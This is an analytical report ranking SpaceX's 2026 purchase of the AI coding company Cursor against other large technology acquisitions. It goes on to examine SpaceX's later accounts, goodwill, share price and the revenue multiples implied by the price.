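Rankings of technology deals go out of date quickly. *Elon Musk's $44 billion Twitter takeover* (Daniel, 2022) ranked Musk's purchase of Twitter third in April 2022. The Daily Star's *10 biggest tech acquisitions of the decade*, published before Google completed its purchase of the security company Wiz, ranked it fifth. Peony's *20 Biggest Tech Acquisitions*, which covers deals that closed up to mid-August 2026, ranks it eighth. The list is a marketing page by Peony, which sells software for sharing confidential documents during acquisitions, but most of its prices match news reports.

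The table ranks the eight largest technology purchases by headline price and adds Wiz for comparison. The xAI price comes from a Reuters report in The Star, *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), and the VMware terms come from a Bloomberg story, *Broadcom splashes $61 billion for mega-acquisition of cloud giant VMware* (Bass and Baker, 2022). The closing values of VMware and EMC are estimates based on the deal terms.

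| Completed | Buyer and target | Value at announcement | Value at closing | Payment | Debt included? | Source for the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | SpaceX–xAI | $250 billion | $250 billion | Shares, some cash | No | The Star |
| 2023 | Broadcom–VMware | $61 billion, or $69 billion with debt | About $84 billion | Cash and shares | Only in the $69 billion | Bass and Baker |
| 2023 | Microsoft–Activision Blizzard | $68.7 billion | $68.7 billion | Cash | Yes, minus cash | Peony |
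| 2016 | Dell–EMC | $67 billion | About $58 billion | Cash and shares | No | Daniel |
| 2026 | SpaceX–Cursor | $60 billion | $60 billion | Shares | No | Peony |
| 2026 | Investor group–Electronic Arts | $55 billion | $55 billion | Cash | Yes, minus cash | Peony |
| 2022 | AMD–Xilinx | $35 billion | $49 billion | Shares | No | Daniel, Peony |
| 2022 | Musk–Twitter | $44 billion | $44 billion | Cash | No | Peony |
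| 2026 | Google–Wiz | $32 billion | $32 billion | Cash | No | Peony |

The investor group that bought the video game publisher Electronic Arts included Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the investment firm Silver Lake. The group completed the purchase on 4 August, ten days before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor.

### Value at announcement and at closing

Three of these deals changed a lot in value before closing because the buyer paid partly or wholly in shares. In 2020, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Xilinx for $35 billion of its own stock. AMD's shares then rose, and the deal was worth $49 billion when it closed in 2022.

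The price of VMware, which makes software that lets one server do the work of several, rose even more. Broadcom offered VMware's shareholders either $142.50 in cash or 0.2520 of a Broadcom share for each VMware share, and ended up paying cash for half of the shares and stock for the other half. Broadcom's stock rose from about $530 at the announcement to about $980 at closing, so the stock offer was worth about $247 per VMware share. For roughly 430 million VMware shares, Broadcom paid about $31 billion in cash and $53 billion in stock.

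The $69 billion that The Daily Star and Peony give for VMware matches the $61 billion price announced in May 2022 plus the $8 billion of net debt that Broadcom took over, not the deal's value at closing.

The value of Dell's purchase of EMC, a maker of data storage systems, fell between announcement and closing. Dell paid about $24 in cash for each EMC share, plus about 0.11 of a new tracking share, which investors expected to follow the price of VMware, a company EMC mostly owned. Dell valued the package at about $33 per EMC share when it announced the deal. But the tracking shares traded well below VMware's own, and the package was worth only about $29 at closing, or about $58 billion for EMC's roughly 2 billion shares.

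Cursor's price was fixed in dollars, so it was still $60 billion at closing, or about $63.3 billion at that day's share price. By value at closing, Cursor passes EMC and ranks fourth, behind xAI, VMware and Activision Blizzard. If xAI is excluded, Cursor ranks third, its highest rank under any of these rules.

Announcement dates can also mislead when an agreed deal is mistaken for a completed one. Daniel wrote in April 2022 that Microsoft had completed its purchase of the game publisher Activision Blizzard that January, when it had only agreed to it. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the purchase, the UK regulator at first blocked it, and Microsoft took 21 months to close it. Netflix's agreement to buy Warner Bros. for $82.7 billion would also rank above Cursor in a list of announced deals, but Netflix abandoned it in February 2026.

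### Whether to count xAI

SpaceX's $250 billion purchase of xAI was the largest acquisition of any kind in nominal dollars. According to financial data from LSEG cited by The Star, the previous record was the British phone company Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of Germany's Mannesmann in 2000. Voronoi, a data graphics website, puts that deal at $183 billion. *S&C Advises xAI in Acquisition by SpaceX in Historic $250 Billion Deal* (2026), from xAI's lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, more narrowly calls the xAI deal the largest purchase of a private company.

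However, no independent buyer had agreed to pay $250 billion for xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributed the figure to people familiar with the deal. SpaceX paid almost entirely in its own shares, which had no stock market price in February. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company. They would have received the same fifth if the deal had valued the companies at $2 trillion and $500 billion, but the record would have been twice as large.

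When SpaceX acquired xAI, a small cash option was the only part of the payment with a fixed dollar value. Each xAI share was exchanged for 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, but some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash instead, according to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. That implies a price of about $527 for a SpaceX share at the time. Everyone else received only stock, so what mattered to them was the ratio between the two companies' valuations.

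Peony leaves SpaceX's purchase of xAI out of its ranking because Musk controlled both companies, and it considers the deal closer to a reorganization than a sale. *The Common Control Troika*, a blog post by Development Corporate, calls the merger a "defensive financial roll-up" and argues that SpaceX avoided the kind of valuation that independent parties would have negotiated. IFR's *SpaceX purchase of xAI brings relief* (2026) notes that Musk controlled both sides but counts the deal as the largest ever.

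There is a good case for counting the xAI deal, because both companies had outside investors whose holdings changed. SpaceX's other shareholders gave up a fifth of their stake in a profitable satellite business and received part of an AI company that was losing billions. xAI should therefore be on a list of how much ownership changed hands, but not on a list of what buyers have paid for technology companies, because Musk had influence over both buyer and seller. Cursor belongs on both lists, since its founders and investors could have refused SpaceX's offer in April and taken the funding round instead.

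The question would be harder to settle if SpaceX merged with Tesla, which Musk runs without holding a majority of the votes.

### Whether media companies count as technology

Peony and The Daily Star both put Disney's $71.3 billion purchase of most of 21st Century Fox first in their technology rankings. That's an odd choice, because both were media companies. Fox owned film studios, television channels and 30% of the streaming service Hulu. Disney wanted Fox's films and programs partly for its own streaming service, but if that made the purchase a technology deal, most large media deals of the past decade would count too.

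The two lists also apply the rule unevenly. Both omit AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, the owner of HBO and Warner Bros., which was completed in 2018 for about $85 billion, or $109 billion with debt. AT&T ran phone and internet networks, so this was at least as much a technology deal as Disney–Fox.

Among the media deals, AOL's purchase of Time Warner, announced in January 2000, has the strongest case for counting as a technology acquisition because AOL was an internet company. Voronoi values it at $182 billion. AOL paid in its own shares near the height of the dot-com boom, and the combined company wrote off $99 billion in 2002. Lists that cover only the last decade leave the deal out.

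With xAI and these three media deals included, the Cursor deal falls to eighth. It may since have fallen to ninth. The *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*, a quarterly survey of venture capital, reported that the US Department of Justice had approved Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026). That purchase is also larger than the Cursor deal.

A more consistent rule would classify each deal by what the target sold. Time Warner and Fox mostly sold films, television and advertising, so neither would count as a technology acquisition. Activision Blizzard and Electronic Arts are less clear, because they sell entertainment in the form of software. Excluding game publishers would move Cursor up one place, to fourth if the xAI deal is counted.

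### Equity value and enterprise value

Some headline prices are also equity values, while others are enterprise values. Cursor's $60 billion is an equity value, and subtracting the cash it held in January gives about $57.3 billion. Microsoft paid Activision Blizzard's shareholders about $75 billion, but the headline price of $68.7 billion excludes Activision's net cash.

Putting every deal on the same basis narrows some gaps, but Cursor's rank at announcement is still fifth by either equity value or enterprise value. By equity value, VMware was worth $61 billion, only $1 billion more than Cursor. By enterprise value, Cursor's lead over Electronic Arts shrinks from $5 billion to a little over $2 billion. Granda estimated that xAI had nearly $30 billion of debt at the time of the merger, so its enterprise value was up to about $280 billion, depending on how much cash it held.

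Debt that a buyer takes over is different from debt that it raises to pay the price. The buyers of Electronic Arts financed the $55 billion purchase with roughly $36 billion of equity and $20 billion of new loans, so adding the loans to the price would count them twice. The same is true of the roughly $13 billion that banks lent for the Twitter purchase.

### Adjusting for inflation

Older deals look smaller than they were because a dollar bought more then. US consumer prices nearly doubled between early 2000 and mid-2026. The figures below are adjusted for inflation using the consumer price index for the month each deal was announced. For the technology deals, they are accurate to within a few billion dollars.

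| Deal | Announced | Price then | Rise in prices since | Price in mid-2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL–Time Warner | January 2000 | $182 billion | 97% | About $360 billion |
| Dell–EMC | October 2015 | $67 billion | 40% | About $94 billion |
| Microsoft–Activision Blizzard | January 2022 | $68.7 billion | 18% | About $81 billion |
| Broadcom–VMware, with debt | May 2022 | $69 billion | 14% | About $79 billion |
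| JDS Uniphase–SDL | July 2000 | $41 billion | 93% | About $79 billion |
| SpaceX–Cursor | June 2026 | $60 billion | None | $60 billion |

In 2026 dollars, EMC moves from fourth to second among technology deals, behind xAI, and Cursor drops to sixth. SDL, a maker of lasers for fiber-optic networks, enters the list above Cursor. Its competitor JDS Uniphase agreed to buy it with stock, but JDS Uniphase's share price collapsed before the deal closed in 2001, and SDL's owners received shares worth less than half the announced price. By value at closing, SDL would rank below Cursor even after adjusting for inflation.

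Adjusting for inflation also means that SpaceX's $250 billion purchase of xAI no longer holds the overall record. In mid-2026 dollars, Vodafone's purchase of Mannesmann cost about $400 billion by LSEG's count or $360 billion by Voronoi's, and AOL's purchase of Time Warner cost about $360 billion.

Here is how Cursor's rank changes with the main rules.

| Rule | Cursor's rank | Larger deals |
|---|---|---|
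| Headline price, technology targets | 5th | xAI, VMware, Activision Blizzard, EMC |
| Same, without xAI | 4th | VMware, Activision Blizzard, EMC |
| Peony's rule: without xAI, with Disney–Fox | 5th | Fox, VMware, Activision Blizzard, EMC |
| With xAI and the three media deals | 8th | xAI, Time Warner (twice), Fox, VMware, Activision Blizzard, EMC |
| Equity value at closing, technology targets | 4th | xAI, VMware, Activision Blizzard |
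| Headline price in 2026 dollars, technology targets | 6th | xAI, EMC, Activision Blizzard, VMware, SDL |

### The second-largest purchase of a venture-backed company

Cursor ranks higher among venture-backed companies, which raise money from specialized funds that buy shares in young companies. On the day of the signing, Lazarus wrote that some people thought the deal might be the largest purchase ever of a venture-backed startup. Stanford and colleagues placed it second, behind xAI. Both rankings can be right, because the order again depends on whether xAI counts.

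Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz in March 2026 ranks a distant third. Wiz had turned down $23 billion in 2024. Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp, worth $22 billion when it closed in 2014, had held the record for more than a decade. Cursor cost almost twice as much as Wiz and 2.7 times as much as WhatsApp. Adjusted for inflation, WhatsApp cost about $31 billion in 2026 dollars, roughly half the price of Cursor.

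PitchBook's ranking counts only the first event that lets investors turn most of a company's shares into cash or tradable stock, such as an IPO or the sale of a majority stake. Twitter and Slack also started with venture money, but their acquisitions don't count because both companies had already gone public when Musk and Salesforce bought them. If later sales counted, Twitter's $44 billion sale would take third place from Wiz, but Cursor would still be second.

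xAI has such a large effect that PitchBook's analysts have reported figures with and without it. xAI and Wiz made up 81.2% of the value of all exits from venture-backed companies in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). xAI alone accounted for 72%, as GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* reported. The remaining $97.3 billion was still the highest quarterly total since late 2021. GamesBeat also called Wiz the largest corporate purchase of a venture-backed company on record, "SpaceX aside". By that rule, Cursor took the record from Wiz five months after Google completed the purchase.

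### AI companies and deals that stop short of a purchase

IDC, a market research firm, called the Cursor purchase the largest deal in the history of AI software. That is true only if the purchase of xAI is excluded. xAI also owned X and some of the world's largest data centers, so it was not purely an AI company. It had valued X at $33 billion, net of debt, when it acquired X in 2025. Even without X, xAI's price was more than three times Cursor's.

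Most other full purchases of AI companies have been far smaller. GamesBeat reported that the chipmaker Marvell paid $6 billion for Celestial AI, which develops connections between AI chips. Some of the largest payments for AI technology and staff have gone to companies that the payer did not buy.

Meta paid about $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale stayed independent. The price valued the whole company at about $29 billion. The deal is hard to rank against full acquisitions because $14.3 billion bought only about half of Scale, while $29 billion overstates what Meta spent.

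In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license technology from Groq, an AI chip designer unrelated to SpaceX's Grok. Nvidia also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff, but it gained no ownership of the company. Groq kept its cloud business and could still sell the same technology to others because the license was not exclusive. SpaceX, by contrast, acquired all of Cursor's revenue and contracts, along with its debts and legal risks.

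PitchBook's definition excludes the Scale and Groq deals because neither buyer acquired a majority of the shares. That works for measuring what investors received from selling companies, but it is less useful for measuring what large companies spend to get AI engineers and technology, which was a large part of SpaceX's reason for buying Cursor. If SpaceX had declined to buy Cursor in June, its $10 billion payment for joint work would have resembled Nvidia's deal with Groq, and it wouldn't have appeared in any ranking of acquisitions. Cursor ranks second to xAI among AI deals, even at the highest figures for Scale and Groq.

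### How old the targets were and what they earned

Cursor stands out more for its age than for its price. It was four when SpaceX agreed to buy it, while the three independent companies that cost more were between 24 and 42 years old.

| Target | Started | Age at agreement | Revenue before the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMC | 1979 | 36 | $24.4 billion (2014) |
| VMware | 1998 | 24 | $12.9 billion (year to January 2022) |
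| Activision Blizzard | 1979 | 42 | $8.8 billion (2021) |
| Electronic Arts | 1982 | 43 | $7.5 billion (year to March 2025) |
| Twitter | 2006 | 16 | $5.1 billion (2021) |
| xAI, including X | 2023 | Almost 3 | $3.2 billion (2025) |
| Cursor | 2022 | 4 | $2.6 billion to $4 billion (annualized) |
| Wiz | 2020 | 5 | Over $500 million (annualized) |
| WhatsApp | 2009 | Almost 5 | About $10 million (2013) |

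Cursor had less revenue than any of the five older companies at the top of the table, and the gap was larger than the table shows. The older companies' figures are sales over a full year, while Cursor's is annualized. Because its sales had been doubling every few months, Cursor must have sold much less than that figure over the previous twelve months.

The buyers of the older companies had different reasons for buying than SpaceX did. Bass and Baker reported that VMware had struggled to keep growing. Broadcom expected VMware's sales to rise by only around 5% a year and planned to make money by raising profit margins, having cut costs by 60% to 70% at two software businesses it had bought earlier. SpaceX could not have justified its price for Cursor that way, because Cursor had barely begun to earn a gross profit. SpaceX needed Cursor's sales to keep growing quickly, or Cursor's data and engineers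 to improve Grok.

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp is the closest precedent for paying so much for so young a company, but Facebook was buying an audience of about 600 million users, at roughly $37 each. Cursor had a little over 1 million daily users in April, by Granda's count, so the price was nearly $60,000 each. Many of Cursor's users were professional programmers whose employers paid for the product, while WhatsApp charged its users a dollar a year or nothing.

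## August to December 2026: accounts, sales and share price after the purchase

SpaceX published its third-quarter results on 20 October 2026. They were the first to include Cursor, which SpaceX had owned since 14 August, the last 48 days of the quarter. Revenue was $14.6 billion, 161% more than a year earlier. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, its first as a listed company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

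| Segment | Third-quarter revenue | Analysts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $7.56 billion | $6.47 billion |
| Connectivity | $5.25 billion | $4.92 billion |
| Space | $1.77 billion | $1.46 billion |
| Total | $14.6 billion | $12.86 billion |

The AI segment, which SpaceX now calls Super Intelligence, overtook Starlink's segment. The AI segment's revenue grew by $5 billion in three months, from $2.56 billion in the second quarter.

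Much of that growth came from renting out computers. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use the Colossus 1 data center, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). If Anthropic paid the full rate all quarter, that would be $3.75 billion, or half of the segment's revenue. According to SiliconANGLE, all of SpaceX's cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter.

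SpaceX attributed the AI segment's growth over the year to new cloud agreements, the Cursor purchase and wider use of Grok, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Advertising, mostly inherited from X, brought in $538 million. The other $7.02 billion came under "solutions and infrastructure", which could include both Anthropic's rent and programmers' monthly subscriptions. Neither Gerut nor EconoTimes gave a figure for Cursor alone.

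### How much Cursor could have added

Cursor's contribution can be estimated from its annualized revenue before the purchase:

revenue while SpaceX owned Cursor = annualized revenue × 48 ÷ 365

The lowest estimate uses the $2.6 billion figure that the market news site Barchart and others reported in June, which probably left out individual subscribers. The middle one uses Sacra's estimate of about $4 billion for May. The highest assumes that sales grew by half after May, which would be slower than their growth earlier in the year.

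| Annualized revenue | Revenue in 48 days | Share of AI revenue | Share of SpaceX's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.6 billion | $342 million | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| $4 billion | $526 million | 7.0% | 3.6% |
| $6 billion | $789 million | 10.4% | 5.4% |

Even the highest estimate of Cursor's contribution is less than a sixth of the $5 billion increase in AI revenue since the second quarter, so SpaceX's AI business would have nearly tripled its sales without Cursor.

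Cursor may have mattered more to how AI revenue compared with forecasts, which it beat by about $1.1 billion. If analysts had left Cursor out of their models, it would explain between a third and half of that difference on the two lower estimates. But some analysts had probably included it, since SpaceX had said in June that it expected to close the purchase during the quarter.

The fourth quarter will be SpaceX's first full quarter owning Cursor. At $4 billion a year, Cursor would add about $1 billion in sales, still little more than a quarter of Anthropic's rent.

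Cursor's revenue has one advantage over the rent from Anthropic because it comes from people who use AI in their work. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued in an October interview that the AI building boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI. SpaceX did not disclose how much of its AI revenue came from such businesses, EconoTimes reported. SpaceX already depends on their demand indirectly, since Anthropic can keep paying its rent only if its own customers or investors keep supplying the money. Cursor gives SpaceX some direct access to that demand, although many of Cursor's best-known customers are technology companies too.

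### Why the recorded price can differ from $60 billion

The merger agreement valued SpaceX's shares at their seven-day average price of about $129. US accounting rules required SpaceX to record them at their market price on the day it took control of Cursor, about $136.20.

The rules also separate payment for the company from payment for its employees' future work. If an employee has to stay for two more years to earn a stock award, SpaceX records the part of the award that pays for those years as a staff cost over that period, not as part of the purchase price.

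| What SpaceX gave | Value at $136.20 a share | Treatment in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 391 million shares | $53.3 billion | Purchase price, except shares that holders must earn again |
| Options on 44.4 million shares | Up to $6.0 billion, before exercise prices | Purchase price for past work, staff cost for future work |
| 29.1 million unvested stock units | $4.0 billion | Purchase price for past work, staff cost for future work |

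The revest agreements could lower the recorded purchase price. When founders agree to give up stock if they leave, accountants generally treat that stock as pay for future work. If the four founders put half of their shares under such conditions, about $5.7 billion would move from the purchase price to staff costs. SpaceX could also value the shares at a discount because securities law stopped the new owners from selling them for six months. A 5% discount would lower the price by about another $2.4 billion.

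The recorded price would be about $45 billion with both adjustments and no options or stock units counted, and around $60 billion with no adjustments and most of the options and units counted. These are estimates from the share counts, not SpaceX's own figures. If the recorded price were $50 billion, the rest of the $60 billion would appear as staff costs in later years, so the lower figure would not mean that SpaceX had negotiated a discount.

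### Goodwill and what a write-down would mean

SpaceX has to divide the purchase price among the things it bought. Cursor's cash and other recorded assets, less its liabilities, came to only about $2.55 billion in January. SpaceX also has to value assets that Cursor's own accounts largely left out, such as its software, customer relationships and brand. The rest of the price is goodwill, which includes the value of the engineers as a team and of the improvements SpaceX hopes Cursor will bring to Grok.

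If the recorded price was $55 billion, the net assets were worth $2.5 billion, and the software, customers and brand were worth $10 billion, goodwill would be $42.5 billion before a tax adjustment that would raise it somewhat. SpaceX has up to a year after the closing to revise its first valuations, so it could move billions between goodwill and the other assets until August 2027.

The split affects future profits because SpaceX must amortize software and customer relationships, spreading their cost over the years it expects to benefit from them, but does not amortize goodwill. In the example, $10 billion spread over five years would cost $2 billion a year, or about $263 million for the 48 days. If employees still had to earn another $3 billion of stock awards over three years, that would add about $130 million over the same 48 days.

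Cursor's gross profit was probably smaller than those charges. Its gross margin had only just turned positive in April. Even if the margin had risen to 20%, annualized revenue of $4 billion would have produced about $105 million of gross profit in 48 days, before Cursor paid its engineers. So Cursor probably reduced SpaceX's reported operating profit in the third quarter. But the amortization and stock charges use no cash, and a buyer records them even when the business it bought is doing well.

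The Cursor brand is likely to be a small asset with a short useful life. Two days before the closing, Forrester (2026) reported in *SpaceX wrapping $60bn Cursor acquisition* that Cursor had told its staff the name might disappear from future software. SpaceX already had a new name in mind when it took control, so it had little reason to assign much of the price to the old one.

SpaceX must check at least once a year whether its goodwill is still worth the recorded amount, and write down any shortfall as a loss. But it does this by comparing the market value of a whole business unit with the unit's recorded value, and the unit may be much larger than the company it bought. Suppose SpaceX tests its entire AI business as one unit, with a recorded value of $150 billion and a market value of $400 billion. If Cursor's value fell from $55 billion to $15 billion, the unit would still be worth $360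 billion, and SpaceX would not have to write anything down.

Because Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI when they merged, SpaceX recorded xAI's assets at their old book values, not at the $250 billion it paid. The AI business therefore has a low recorded value compared with what investors think it is worth. This gap makes a write-down less likely, and the purchase of Cursor could fail commercially without ever causing one.

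A write-down could also happen while Cursor was growing, if investors became less willing to pay for AI companies. It would mean that SpaceX's managers no longer expected Cursor to be worth what the accounts showed. It would not cost SpaceX cash or make Cursor's former owners return shares, and SpaceX's shareholders had already accepted the dilution in August.

Part of the recorded goodwill may reflect the price of SpaceX's stock more than the quality of Cursor's business. If Morningstar was right that a SpaceX share was worth $62, the 391 million shares that SpaceX recorded at about $53 billion were worth $24 billion. A later write-down of $29 billion would then correct for the overvalued shares, even if Cursor had done as well as SpaceX hoped.

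### Cursor's business under SpaceX

SpaceX released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, two days before it completed the purchase. Cursor described the model as an early look at what the two companies could build together. Forrester reported that the companies also planned to integrate their teams. They could start quickly because they had been working together since April under the compute agreement. SpaceX might therefore have had much of Grok 4.6 without buying Cursor.

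The third-quarter results came too early to show how customers responded to the main changes. OpenAI had announced that it would withdraw its models but had not yet done so, and the name Grok Build was introduced two months after the quarter ended. If customers leave because they lose a favorite model or dislike the Grok brand, that will show up in later results.

Just before the closing, Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas estimated that Cursor would have $33 billion in annual recurring revenue in 2030. His bank was one of those that sold SpaceX's IPO. The estimate is higher than the whole AI segment's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $30 billion. To reach it from $4 billion in mid-2026, Cursor would have to grow by about 60% a year until the end of 2030. Cursor grew far faster than that before the purchase, but few companies keep up such a rate for so long.

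Jonas thought progress at Cursor could do much to lift SpaceX's stock toward $600, his figure for a very favorable outcome. Very few of the investors he spoke with were optimistic about SpaceX's AI business beyond renting out computers. The October results gave those investors little reason to change their minds, since rent was the only part of AI revenue that had clearly become large.

### The share price and what the sellers now hold

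SpaceX's stock recovered after the closing. Following the August results, analysts had gone from expecting a loss of $1.5 billion for 2026 to expecting a profit of $3.1 billion, with AI responsible for most of the improvement (S&P Global, 2026). By 13 October the shares were well above the average price SpaceX had used to pay for Cursor, according to Google's page for the stock.

| Date | SpaceX share price | Value of the 391 million shares | Value including stock units and options |
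|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day average before closing | About $129 | $50.5 billion | $60.0 billion |
| 14 August | $136.20 | $53.3 billion | $63.3 billion |
| 12 October, close | $163.41 | $63.9 billion | $75.9 billion |
| 13 October, early afternoon | $156.76 | $61.3 billion | $72.8 billion |
| About 20 October | About $146 | $57 billion | $68 billion |

The last share price can be inferred from Musk's plan to give a share to every child in America. Gerut calculated that about 72 million shares would be worth $10.5 billion, which implies about $146 each. The stock had therefore lost roughly a tenth of its value in the week or so before the third-quarter results.

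At $146, the 391 million shares are worth about $57 billion, 13% more than at the average price used for the payment. The last column of the table counts each option as a full share and assumes that every employee stays, so it slightly overstates what Cursor's holders have.

The timing of the closing helped the sellers. If SpaceX had calculated the payment at $146 a share, it would have issued about 411 million shares and awards instead of 464.5 million, a difference worth nearly $8 billion at that price. SpaceX's other shareholders bore that cost through dilution, although they also gained when the share price recovered.

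The purchase accounts for almost all of the recent growth in SpaceX's share count. According to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company had 13.58 billion shares on 15 October, about 400 million more than in late July. Cursor's former owners received 391 million of the new shares and hold 2.9% of the company if they have kept them all.

SpaceX's last general lock-up release, on 8 December, will not free most of these shares, because their six-month wait runs until mid-February 2027. The market should be able to absorb them then. All 391 million equal a little over four days of trading at October's average of about 91 million shares a day, as shown on Google's page. Holders are unlikely to sell everything at once, and the revest agreements will prevent some from doing so.

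### Shares as payment for Tesla

SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash and cash equivalents on 30 September, excluding marketable securities, after spending $19.6 billion on capital projects during the quarter. Analysts expect capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, according to Gerut's article, so SpaceX will have strong reasons to keep paying for acquisitions with stock.

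The largest candidate is Tesla, the electric car company that Musk also runs. In its October filing, SpaceX disclosed that it was evaluating a "potential combination" with Tesla. The companies had no agreement, and SpaceX warned that it was uncertain "whether and when any discussions will continue".

Buying Tesla with shares would dilute SpaceX's shareholders far more than buying Cursor did. If the two companies valued Tesla at $1 trillion, a round number for illustration, and SpaceX's shares at $146, SpaceX would have to issue about 6.8 billion new shares. That is 17 times as many as it issued for Cursor's stock, and Tesla's shareholders would own a third of the combined company. A mispricing of SpaceX's stock that shifted a few billion dollars between shareholders in the Cursor deal could shift tens of billions in a deal of that size.

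## What the price implied about AI application companies

SpaceX paid between 15 and 30 times Cursor's annualized revenue, depending on which revenue figure is used. The multiples are slightly lower when based on Cursor's enterprise value of about $57.3 billion.

| Annualized revenue | What it covers | Multiple of equity value | Multiple of enterprise value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | All customers, April | 30 | 28.7 |
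| $2.6 billion | Business customers only, June | 23 | 22 |
| $4 billion | All customers, May (Sacra's estimate) | 15 | 14.3 |

The revenue multiples of 30 and 15 differ mostly because Cursor's revenue roughly doubled after it agreed to the fixed price of $60 billion in April. The April multiple of 30 is better evidence of what the two sides thought Cursor was worth, because either could still have refused the deal. By June, backing out would have cost SpaceX $10 billion, so going ahead cost it only $50 billion more, or 12.5 times revenue of $4 billion. Nordqvist's multiple of 23 leaves out revenue from individual subscribers and is probably too high.

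The price looks steeper when measured against past sales. Estimates for the months between the published figures suggest that Cursor took in roughly $1.5 billion in the year to May, which would make the price about 40 times revenue. Granda used the $2 billion figure and called 30 times revenue "rich but not irrational" for a programming tool that was winning business customers. Whether he was right depends on how fast Cursor grows and how much of its revenue it keeps.

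### The growth and margins that would justify the price

Suppose the buyer takes no cash out of Cursor for five years. The business then has to be worth enough at the end to reward the buyer for the wait and the risk. The discount rate is the yearly return the buyer demands, and 12% is a reasonable assumption, somewhat above what investors usually expect from listed shares. After five years, the business has to be worth:

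$57.3 billion × 1.12⁵ = $101 billion

If investors will then pay 25 times yearly profit for it, Cursor has to earn about $4 billion a year after tax.

The revenue this requires depends on Cursor's gross margin. Suppose Cursor spends half its revenue on engineers, sales and administration, and pays 21% tax on its profit. With a gross margin of 70%, $100 of revenue leaves $70 after the cost of models and chips, $20 after the other costs and about $16 after tax.

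| Gross margin | Profit after tax per $100 of revenue | Revenue needed in year five | Yearly growth from $4 billion | Yearly growth from $2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $28 | $15 billion | 30% | 41% |
| 70% | $16 | $26 billion | 45% | 58% |
| 60% | $8 | $51 billion | 66% | 81% |
| 55% | $4 | $102 billion | 91% | 108% |
| 50% | $0 | No amount is enough | – | – |

The top row is close to ordinary subscription software, which has a gross margin of about 85% according to *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026). Growing 30% a year for five years is hard but plausible for a company that had just doubled its sales in a few months. $60 billion was a defensible price if Cursor could earn ordinary software margins.

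The revenue Cursor needs depends heavily on how much it pays model suppliers. If its gross margin fell from 70% to 60%, its profit on each dollar of revenue would halve, because the engineers and salespeople would cost the same as before, and it would need twice as much revenue. The other assumptions matter less. With a 70% gross margin, raising the discount rate from 12% to 20% increases the required growth from 45% to 55% a year. Cutting the final valuation from 25 to 15 times profit increases it to 60%.

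Cursor had a little over 1 million daily users in April and earned just under $2,000 a year from each. At that rate, it would need around 13 million daily users to reach $26 billion a year. It would need fewer if agents led each programmer to spend more, but heavier use of agents also means Cursor pays more for models.

Morgan Stanley's Adam Jonas forecast $33 billion in revenue for 2030, which would justify the $60 billion price at a gross margin of about 65%. Cursor's margin was barely above zero in April 2026, so the revenue forecast alone is not enough.

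If Cursor grows by 30% a year from $4 billion and reaches a gross margin of 70%, the business is worth about $33 billion today. The other $24 billion would have to come from other gains to SpaceX, most likely better Grok models and the customers they bring. SpaceX can also run Cursor on its own chips and models, but it would then give up the rent that someone else would pay for the chips.

### What investors paid for similar companies

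Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is the independent company most comparable to Cursor. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion* that it raised money three times in 2026, at valuations of $26 billion in May, $48 billion in September and $78 billion in December. Cognition announced in *Do it all with Devin* (2026) that its annualized revenue had risen from $492 million in May to almost $900 million in September, and it reported over $1.4 billion in December (Cognition, 2026).

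Replit and Lovable let people without programming skills build an app by describing it. Replit's valuation reached $9 billion in March, three times what it was six months earlier (Bacudo, 2026, *Replit raises USD $400m, hits USD $9bn AI valuation*). Investors valued Lovable at $6.6 billion in December 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Lovable hits $6.6 billion valuation*) and at $13.3 billion in its latest round (Verdict).

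Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, was valued at $8 billion in December and $11 billion in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026). In September, Harvey (2026) announced a valuation of $15.5 billion. Sierra, which sells AI agents that handle customer service, was valued at $15.8 billion in May, Quartz (2026) reported.

The table divides each valuation by annualized revenue. It gives a range where the revenue figures date from before or after the round, or where sources differ. The revenue figures for Replit, Lovable, Harvey and Sierra are mostly Sacra estimates, taken from *Lovable*, *Sierra*, *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* and Asplund's article. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs with funding rounds in early 2026.

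| Company | Date of price | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, option | April 2026 | $60 billion | $2 billion | 30 |
| Cursor, signing | June 2026 | $60 billion | About $4 billion | 15 |
| Cognition | May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 |
| Cognition | September 2026 | $48 billion | Almost $900 million | About 53 |
| Cognition | December 2026 | $78 billion | Over $1.4 billion | Up to 56 |
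| Replit | March 2026 | $9 billion | $300 million to $525 million | 17 to 30 |
| Lovable | December 2025 | $6.6 billion | $250 million | 26 |
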